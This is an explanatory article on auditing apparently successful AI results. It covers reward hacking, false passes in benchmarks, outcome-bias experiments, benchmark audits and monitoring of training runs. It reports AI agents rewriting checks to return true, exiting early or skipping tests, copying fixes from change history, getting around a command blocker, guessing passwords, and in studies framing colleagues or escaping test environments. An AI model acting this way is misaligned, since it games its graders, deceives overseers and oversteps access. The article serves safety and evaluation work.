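# Auditing apparent successes in AI training and deployment

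## What does it mean to audit a success?

An AI coding agent is assigned to repair a program. Instead, it rewrites the function that checks the repair to always return true. The tests then pass, although the program is still broken.

Auditing a success means deliberately checking a result like this one, even though it already counts as good, to see whether the model achieved it in the intended way. The example resembles real cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes reasoning that an OpenAI model wrote during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The quote shows a plan, but not whether the model went on to pass. But the evaluation group METR, quoted by the US standards agency NIST, observed models in January 2025 trying, "often successfully", to raise their scores by modifying the tests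 or the scoring code.

### How a score comes about

Much of a modern language model's training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug. Each attempt is called an episode, or run. Its transcript records the messages, the commands the model issued, what its tools returned and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A grader gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make what it did in high-scoring episodes more likely and what it did in low-scoring ones less likely.

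Testing works like training but doesn't adjust the model. Evaluators give the model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. A grader marks each attempt, and the share of passes becomes the score people quote.

A grader can be a program, another AI model or a person, and any of them can reward the wrong thing. In the example of the edited check, the grader was a program. In an older experiment that Rogero recounts, a human observer judged whether a simulated claw had grabbed a ball, and the claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which looked the same to the observer. OpenAI built a grading model to favour a "Nerdy" persona, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training learned to mention them.

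Every such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something people want but cannot measure directly. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stand in for working code. A proxy is useful because it usually agrees with the real aim. Reward hacking is scoring well where the two differ, by exploiting the grader or the task setup instead of doing the intended task. In evaluations, people often call this cheating.

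NIST deliberately leaves the model's state of mind out of its definition of cheating, even though the word suggests guilt. A solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the instructions forbade it or the model should have known better. This is for practical reasons, because an unintended solution means the test may no longer measure what the evaluator thinks it measures, and it puts models that stick to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage in any comparison.

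Models can learn misleading shortcuts even without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which models learned to detect pneumonia from labelled chest scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, the models learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

A false pass is an attempt that the grader counts as a success even though it didn't do what the task was meant to require. A false fail is a valid attempt that the grader counts as a failure, such as a correct program that prints its answer with an extra space. In training, a false fail discourages something the model did right, while a false pass rewards something it did wrong and so makes it more common, a point Rogero describes as almost tautological. Failed attempts at cheating earn no reward, so the cheating that training reinforces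 is among the high-scoring attempts, and a developer who reads only the failures will miss it.

### The practices

Developers and evaluators have several ways of looking for false passes, or for the weaknesses that let them through:

- Inspecting high-reward episodes: developers read the transcripts of the training attempts that scored best.
- Re-examining passes: evaluators go back to test runs that passed and work out how the model got there.
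- Investigating sudden gains: a team treats a jump in a score as a possible fault in the grader until it has found the cause.
- Random audits: someone draws cases by lot, whatever their score, so that the check does not depend on anybody's suspicion.
- Pre-mortems: a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why.
- Red teams: people or models get the assignment of finding faults in a system that its builders believe is sound.

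Pre-mortems and red teams can start before there are any results. The other practices need results, mostly good ones, and people tend to check good results less closely than bad ones.

### Why good results get less attention

Part of the explanation is that a failing test prints an error message and holds up the work, while a passing test lets everyone move on. Another part is outcome bias, which psychologists have studied since well before current AI systems existed. It is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome adds nothing to what the person judging already knows about the decision.

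*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments, a set of five studies. In the first, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in another version elsewhere in the questionnaire. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They had all the relevant information the physician had, so the outcome should have made no difference to their ratings.

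The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Over all the matched pairs of cases, successes scored 0.70 points higher. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, often because they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

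The students may have read something into the medical cases, such as a careless surgeon. The third study therefore used bets on a fair roulette wheel, with 40 participants and a scale from 30 to −30. Participants rated a man who passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In the fourth study, 29 participants also predicted how competent the physician would be in future. The outcome had a statistically significant but small effect on these predictions, about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

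The fifth study is the most informative because the better decision maker got the worse outcome. The 111 participants imagined that a fellow student was choosing decks of cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. In one condition, the student drew first from a mystery deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary deck, half red and half black. Each participant saw the student either win both times or lose both times. Switching is right after a loss but a mistake after a win, since a red card is a sign that the mystery deck may be rich in red. The student who lost therefore made the better decision. Of the 29 participants who saw the student win, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

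Twenty students is a small sample for a famous first experiment, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online, under a plan that they had registered in advance. Each person saw one outcome, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. The gap was larger than in the original:

| Who chose the operation | Baron and Hershey: success | Baron and Hershey: failure | Aiyer and colleagues: success | Aiyer and colleagues: failure |
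|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Most of Baron and Hershey's students held that outcomes should not count in judging a decision, whereas only 44 of the people in the newer study took that view. Those 44 still rated the successful decision 0.75 points higher.

These experiments support only limited conclusions about auditing. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither experiment had a group that heard no outcome, so the ratings do not show whether success raises people's opinion of a decision or failure lowers it. The participants also could not look further into a case, so the experiments did not test whether people check successful decisions less. That is a plausible inference from the well-established finding that people rate such decisions more highly.

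Experiments on near misses, in which chance helped to avert a failure, come closer to the case of a false pass. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss got ratings similar to those of the successful manager, and both managers' ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed.

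Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect later decisions. In computer experiments, participants planned daily operations and could consult estimates of wheel damage. In one experiment, everyone saw data on past failures, but only one group got an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more readily than the other.

This need not be a mistake. Someone who learns that earlier missions came through a hazard unharmed has some evidence that the hazard is milder than it looked, and should lower the estimated probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that it does not fit well, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. In a follow-up, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin tie the effect to interpretation, with people underestimating later danger when they see a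 near miss as a disaster that did not occur (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

None of these participants was judging an AI system, so the evidence applies only by analogy. A near miss is like a false pass in that a flawed process led to a result that was recorded as good. But a team that keeps relying on luck will eventually have a visible failure to investigate, while an exploit can work every time as long as the grader stays the same, so rerunning the same test won't reveal the flaw.

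### The case for looking at failures first

Attention to failures is sometimes justified. Baron and Hershey themselves defend judging by results in many ordinary situations. They argue that a bad outcome, such as a space-shuttle accident, is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when an outsider knows little about how someone reached it. They add that judging by results makes even more sense when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

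Reading failures is also often a faster way to find problems than reading passes. Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 runs and fails 100. Half of the failures reveal a fault worth fixing, and 2% of the passes (18 runs) are false. A reviewer would find one fault for every two failures read, but would have to read 50 passes on average to find one false pass. Each failure probably takes less time to read too, because an error message shows where the run went wrong. A reviewer with only one afternoon should therefore start with the failures.

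People may learn more from failures, too, at least from severe ones. *The more severe the merrier* (Keith, Horvath and Klamar, 2020) reports two studies that used written scenarios of typical errors, one about university life with 216 participants and one about work with 121. More severe consequences led to more learning from the error. Because the errors were imagined, this is modest evidence about what a team does after a real one.

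Some of the attention that failures attract has little to do with how informative they are. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2015 study of basketball coaches by Lefgren, Platt and Price. The coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow and they could learn hardly anything from it that they would not have learned from a narrow win.

Baron and Hershey's defence also assumes that the judge sees the true outcome, so judging by results doesn't protect against a party that can alter the record of those results. The agent that rewrote its own check broke this assumption, because the evaluator saw a recorded outcome that the agent itself had produced.

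The arithmetic also depends on the task. On a very hard benchmark, passes are rare. If a model passes 50 of 1,000 runs and 10 of those passes are false, a reader finds one false pass in every five passing transcripts, and can read all 50 in a small fraction of the time the 950 failures would take. Even in the first example, reading failures will never reveal any of the 18 false passes, and a team that corrects only false fails can only raise its score. Whether the failures deserve most of the reading time depends on how common false passes are. The 2% in the example was made up, so a team has to read some passes to find the rate for its own system.

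## How can a high score be wrong without anyone noticing?

The share of passes that are false depends on how often a model cheats, how often the cheating works and how hard the task is. Difficulty is easy to overlook, but an amount of cheating that hardly matters on an easy benchmark can produce half of the passes on a hard one.

### The share of passes that are false

Suppose that a model cheats in a fraction c of its attempts, and that these attempts pass with probability q. The remaining attempts, a fraction 1 − c, are honest and pass with probability p. False passes then make up cq of all attempts and honest passes make up (1 − c)p, so the share of passes that are false is

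cq / (cq + (1 − c)p).

Take c = 2% and q = 0.9. In 1,000 attempts the model cheats 20 times and gets away with it 18 times, however hard the task is. Only the number of honest passes changes with difficulty:

| Honest pass rate (p) | Honest passes | False passes | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 588 | 18 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 196 | 18 | 8% |
| 0.02 | about 20 | 18 | 48% |
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 100% |

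On tasks that the model would pass 60% of the time without cheating, the cheating raises the pass rate to 60.6%, which nobody would notice. On tasks it would pass 2% of the time, the cheating nearly doubles the pass rate, to 3.8%, and a team could easily mistake the difference for progress. A reviewer who opens passes at random has to read about 34 to find a false one on the 60% tasks, but only about two on the 2% tasks. Passes on the hardest tasks are therefore the ones to check first.

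Some evaluators deliberately use tests that no correct solution can pass. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems in which one expected value in the visible test file is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments on these problems with 20,111 agents instructed to leave the tests alone and to write ABORT if they could not complete the task. Any agent that passed had cheated, so evaluators could identify the cheating without reading transcripts.

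The table keeps c and q fixed, but both may change with difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the answer, in simple games so that a program could record every use. Five models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, and most cheated more often as the games got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar tendency for eight models on twenty coding tasks, although it measures difficulty only roughly, by how much the rewards varied. If c rose from 2% to 5% on the hardest tasks, 70% of the passes at p = 0.02 would be false.

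*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports evidence in the other direction. For every model tested, a smaller share of passing solutions cheated on a hard set of programming problems than on an easier one. The paper suggests this is because cheating is also harder on complex problems, which means a lower q in the formula. With q = 0.1, only 9% of the passes at p = 0.02 would be false. So the share of false passes rises with difficulty only when honest success falls faster than successful cheating. That is likely for exploits that bypass the task, such as rewriting the function that checks the answer, because they take the same effort however hard the task is.

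### Correcting only the disappointing errors

Graders make mistakes in both directions, and a team that investigates only low scores will correct only the mistakes that lower scores. Suppose that a model's true score is 50. There is a 20% chance that a fault in the test setup adds 10 points and a 20% chance that one subtracts 10 points; otherwise the score is correct. A team that checks nothing will report 50 on average. If the team instead investigates every 40 and fixes the fault, but accepts every 60, its reports will average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 52, which is 2 points too high even though every correction was right.

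The team may not notice, because its individual reports have improved, with 20% of them now wrong instead of 40%. The harm appears when someone combines many reports, because errors tend to cancel out without any checks, whereas one-sided checking leaves only errors that overstate the model's performance. In this example, an average over more than six independent benchmarks has a larger mean squared error with one-sided checking than with no checking.

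Physicists have worried about a related problem for decades. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe "stopping bias", in which researchers look for mistakes until the result agrees with what they expected, then stop. The best-known suspected case they cite is a series of four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940, which differ from later values by about 17 km per second. They also compared past measurements of four particle properties with the averages published before each one, and found that the measurements were closer to those earlier averages than to the modern values. They caution that shared techniques could explain this, and that nobody can say conclusively whether bias affected the results.

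In physics, this habit biases results towards the accepted value. A developer usually expects a new model to beat the old one, so the same habit would bias scores upwards. Physicists counter it by hiding the answer until the analysis is complete. When Frank Dunnington measured a property of the electron in 1932, he asked a machinist to build part of the apparatus at an angle close to 340 degrees and kept the exact angle hidden from himself so that he could not calculate the final result early. For a benchmark, the equivalent would be to decide which tasks are broken before seeing how each decision changes the score.

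A log of grader faults gives some idea of how lopsided the search for errors can be in AI. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which agents revive old software or write engineering programs from a specification. They recorded 28 faults in their own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

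Two of the checks that Liu and colleagues used could hardly have found a lenient grader: testing whether the prescribed method could reach the required accuracy, and looking for models that failed in the same way. Graders may still be too strict more often than they are too lenient.

The more serious of the two faults that made grading too lenient was in a task to write a fluid-flow simulator. One 134-line program simulated nothing. It evaluated formulas printed in the task description and filled in zero for a diagnostic that it should have calculated, and the grader used that figure without recomputing it. The program passed every check once Liu and colleagues renamed one of its outputs. They withdrew their earlier claim that passing the exact checks proved that models had written genuine simulators. When they read the code, they found that the three strongest models had written real simulators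 and deserved their passes, but the scores alone were no evidence of this.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A high score can mislead even when the grader is perfect, because luck probably raised the highest of several noisy scores. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect. If three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their values have errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85.

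The effect shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that overestimate from 0.22 after a consultant found an error in their simulation.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be the right decision. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the problem is believing the estimate. A company can sensibly release whichever version of a model scored best, but it should expect that version to do somewhat worse on new tasks than it did on the test.

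Language-model leaderboards select in this way all the time. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which models fix real problems in open-source software. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, ranked all 173 models on each subset, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the full benchmark, they concluded that luck accounted for about 0.9 points of the leaders' 79.2%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. A gain that small is weak evidence of a better model, though it may still be real, since the previous record holder had probably been lucky as well.

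Developers can also test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) cites Meta, which did this with 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In the paper's scenarios, the 27 variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. Hidden selection was a secondary worry on the Open LLM Leaderboard, however, because 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically significant even if no hidden selection had taken place.

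Retesting a model on fresh tasks helps catch high scores that were due to luck, because a model that was lucky once is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Retesting does much less to catch an exploit if the same kind of grader marks the new tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model also favours exploits. If one of ten versions has learned to fool the grader, that version is likely to score best and become the release candidate.

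### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was also audited. In each task, a model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers had filtered out faulty tasks from an earlier version.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 23, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks,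 the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, only a little above the level where progress had slowed.

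OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the audit was likely to catch tests that were too strict but miss tests that were too lenient. It still found some suspicious successes, including 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had passed even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. These tasks belong at the bottom of the earlier table, where p is close to zero and almost any pass should be checked. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled from its training data that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software.

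OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Such contamination can produce a false pass without any attempt to cheat, because the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. The audit did not estimate how many passes depended on memory, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

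OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the recommendation lasted five months, until an audit ended it in July 2026. By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The stated aim of OpenAI's new audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was to check successes as well as failures. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspect task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

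This time the reviewers also looked for tests that checked too little and could let an incomplete fix pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4%. The two groups differed more on this category than on any other. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the engineers saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had picked out. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with lenient tests produces few failures.

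Besides passing weak tests, some models got false passes on SWE-Bench Pro by copying the correct fix from the project's change history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* recounts that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June for this reason. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited passes on the benchmark directly. Outsiders cannot easily use OpenAI's findings to recalculate old scores because OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, an omission that Ganhotra criticises.

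### The repair of Terminal-Bench

Maintainers can also repair a benchmark instead of abandoning it. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in version 2.1, released on May 6. Nine tasks relied on outside software that had since changed. Eight allowed too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, such as a task that asked for one dialect of the database language SQL and tested for another.

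Most of the agents that the team retested did better on the new version, and the largest gain was about 12 points. These gains corrected old scores that had understated what the agents could do. But all three kinds of fault made valid work fail, and many of the fixes began with reports from users. Z.AI, a model developer, contributed to 11 of the 28. A developer has much more reason to report a task that its model fails unfairly than one that it passes unfairly. If the old version also had tests that were too lenient, this kind of repair would have left them in place.

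The repair hardly changed the order of the agents. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, compared 19 agents on the two versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. False fails had evidently lowered most agents' scores by similar amounts. False passes may affect scores less evenly, because models differ so much in how often they cheat. Across the twelve models that Roth and colleagues tested on their full set of games, the average cheating rate ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. With differences that large, unnoticed false passes could change which model ranks first.

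## How are high-reward training episodes checked for reward hacking?

A false pass in training changes the model, whereas a false pass in a test produces a wrong score that evaluators can correct later. An exploit that the model found once by chance during training can therefore become its usual method before anyone has read a transcript.

### How training reinforces a hack

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

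Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest failures that score 0, and one is a hack that scores 1. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hack's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, while each honest attempt gets −0.38. The update moves the model strongly towards the hack and slightly away from the honest attempts, including any that were nearly right.

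An easier task would have reinforced the hack less. When k of n attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). If three of the honest attempts had also passed, the hack's advantage would have been 1, and if six had passed, it would have been 0.38. Each false pass therefore affects the model most on hard tasks, where false passes also tend to make up the largest share of passes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that training on an easier mix of problems reduced hacking, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

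An earlier benchmark in the same coding environment, *Steering RL Training*, shows how fast a rare hack can spread. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems graded by a function called `run_tests()`. The model was not told that it could replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts, so someone reading episodes at random would have needed to read about 1,100 to find one. Within 80 to 100 training steps, hacks outnumbered correct solutions. By the end of training, the model hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the function.

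### Searching the high scorers

The search for hacks starts with the highest-scoring episodes. Many graders give only a pass or a fail, though, so sorting by reward leaves thousands of episodes tied. Among these, a sensible place to start is with episodes that were the only pass in their group, because they have the largest advantages and so the most influence on the model.

Reviewers can narrow the search for reward hacking by looking at the pass rate for each environment. An environment is a task, or a family of tasks, together with its files, tools and grader. A hack that works in only one environment can raise the pass rate there from near zero while barely changing the average across hundreds of environments.

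A jump may also be real learning, so the next step is to compare the model's results on the visible tests with its results on tests it could not see or alter. *Steering RL Training* counted a solution as a hack if it passed the model's own version of `run_tests()` but failed the original tests. This comparison cannot detect a correct answer obtained illegitimately, for example by copying the official fix, because it passes the hidden tests too, so someone also has to look at what the model did.

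Text searches are the least resource-intensive way to go through the transcripts. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes counting phrases such as `git log --all`, a command that lists a project's full change history, which may include the fix the model is supposed to write. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists the traces that various shortcuts leave. An agent that tampers with the tests may edit `pytest.ini`, a settings file for running them, and one that looks up the answer may search the web for the exact title of the bug report.

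A text search finds only the traces someone thought to list. A monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, can also recognise hacks that nobody has described to it. People then read the flagged episodes, because many of these traces can be innocent. Programmers, for example, have many good reasons to look through a project's history. After confirming a hack, the readers work out which file, permission or grader fault made it possible. They can also search earlier episodes for the same trace to find out when the model began using the hack and how much of the training it may have affected.

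### A monitor on an OpenAI training run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor the training of what was then its most capable model. OpenAI told GPT-4o to look for signs that the agent had skipped or faked tests. GPT-4o also flagged the plan, which Rogero quotes, to make a verification function always return true.

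Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the agent called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the test software skip the tests. Researchers could find both afterwards with a text search, and they used the results as a reference for measuring two versions of the monitor. Recall is the share of real hacks that a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real hacks.

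| What the monitor could read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| The same, plus written reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. The precision figures are probably too low, because flagging any hack other than the two being measured counted as a mistake. The recall figures may be too high, because people had already recognised those two hacks, and nobody can calculate recall for hacks that neither the researchers nor the monitor noticed. Baker and colleagues reported only an impression that their researchers had found few unflagged hacks in programming environments.

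The researchers noticed the early exits at the same time as the monitor flagged them, because a hack that common will appear even in a small sample of transcripts. The monitor was more useful for hacks that worked on only a few tasks. On tasks with weak tests, the agent wrote placeholders instead of working code. On other tasks, it decompiled leftover files that contained the reference solution, read the expected answers out of the test files, or made its own copy of a software library to overwrite the functions that checked its work.

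### Agents that looked up the answer

Coding environments often use real fixes to public software, so the correct answer exists online and sometimes on the same machine. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that kept finding ways to retrieve the answer. The developers had closed the usual leaks by removing each project's links to GitHub, where the code is hosted, and the branches and tags that could lead to later versions. Later in training, the agent tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history with other tools.

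The developers blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. Cutting off the internet entirely was not practical, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve answers with various `git` commands as it became more capable. With the blocker, the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the developers interpret as a new ability to work on long tasks. They also read transcripts by hand and concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

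That conclusion is weaker than a measured rate, since the developers do not say how many transcripts they read. The rule also matches text, so an agent could get past it by assembling the address from pieces. It cannot protect answers already on the machine either. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found such answers in training runs and benchmark tests, copying finished code from a build folder and recovering it from a second copy of the source files. Its developers deleted those copies along with the revealing history, and restored the original test files so that changes to them could not affect the score.

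### Anthropic's reviews in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model cheated over a whole training run. Another Claude model monitored episodes sampled at every training step, looking for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judged whether each attempt had earned reward. In a large family of coding environments, rewarded cheating occurred in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, and the monitor flagged them in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models.

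The rate stayed roughly stable throughout training, which is more reassuring than the 0.06% figure, because the rate would have risen if the model had been learning to use a hack. The figure is not reassuring by itself, since Qwen3-4B started at 0.09%. The comparison with earlier models is less certain because each one trained on a different mix of environments.

The computer-use environments, in which the model operates a graphical desktop, had more serious problems. Early in the same run, reviewers reading transcripts found tasks that opened on a login screen but gave the model no password. Training on these tasks favoured guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic built separate test tasks with a login screen, and every production Claude model tried to get in by guessing every time. An audit of all the computer-use environments found that about half either encouraged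 hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on the mix that included them, and it hacked in around 15% of attempts at unfamiliar computer-use tasks. Checks before training had missed the problem, partly because they relied on older models that could not find the hacks.

Some reward hacks don't involve tampering with tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February its researchers noticed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

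By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. In April, the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included hacking and broken tasks. Some problems are found partly by chance, as in 2026, when a system crash revealed an incident in OpenAI's training.

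### Misbehaviour beyond the original hack

A model that learns a hack in training may also misbehave in situations where that loophole is absent. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about several hacks, through prompts or documents in the training data, and then trained them in coding environments where the hacks worked. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models that learned to hack went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and fake agreement with their training. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where learning a narrow behaviour leads to broad misbehaviour.

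Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. They then put the model in scenarios including one where it was a trading assistant that could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. Misaligned behaviour rose when hacking increased sharply, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack.

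A second replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, trained four open models and had less clear-cut results. Hacking appeared consistently, but wider misalignment depended heavily on the model and the test. One of the most misaligned models framed the colleague in 65% of trials, but its average score across all the tests was only 12.8%. These experiments show that learned hacking can spread into other behaviour, but not that it usually does.

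Anthropic later trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, misbehaved less. Because Anthropic deliberately selected hackable environments, the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few missed hacks would cause in an ordinary mix of environments.

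### Patch, drop, penalise or permit

A developer who has confirmed a hack can patch the environment, drop the episode from the update, penalise the episode, or permit the hack in the prompt. In the last option, which researchers call inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, and removes that instruction afterwards. Developers hope the model will then not treat hacking as a transgression, and so will not generalise from it to other kinds of misbehaviour.

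In the example of eight attempts, the responses change the update as follows:

| Response | What happens to the hack | Hack's advantage | Each honest attempt's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | It scores 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Patch | It fails and scores 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop | It leaves the group | none | 0 |
| Penalise by 2 points | It scores −1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Permit | It scores 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

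Here only the penalty trains the model to avoid the hack. The penalty must be more than 1 point, because a 1-point penalty would give the hack the same reward as the honest failures.

Patching a loophole stops training from rewarding the hack. In the OpenAI run, the rate of each widespread hack fell sharply soon after researchers fixed the fault behind it. But someone has to understand the loophole before it can be patched, and the Qwen agent found new routes after its developers had closed the old ones. A patch also doesn't undo what the model has already learned, which is a reason to go back to an earlier version, as Anthropic did.

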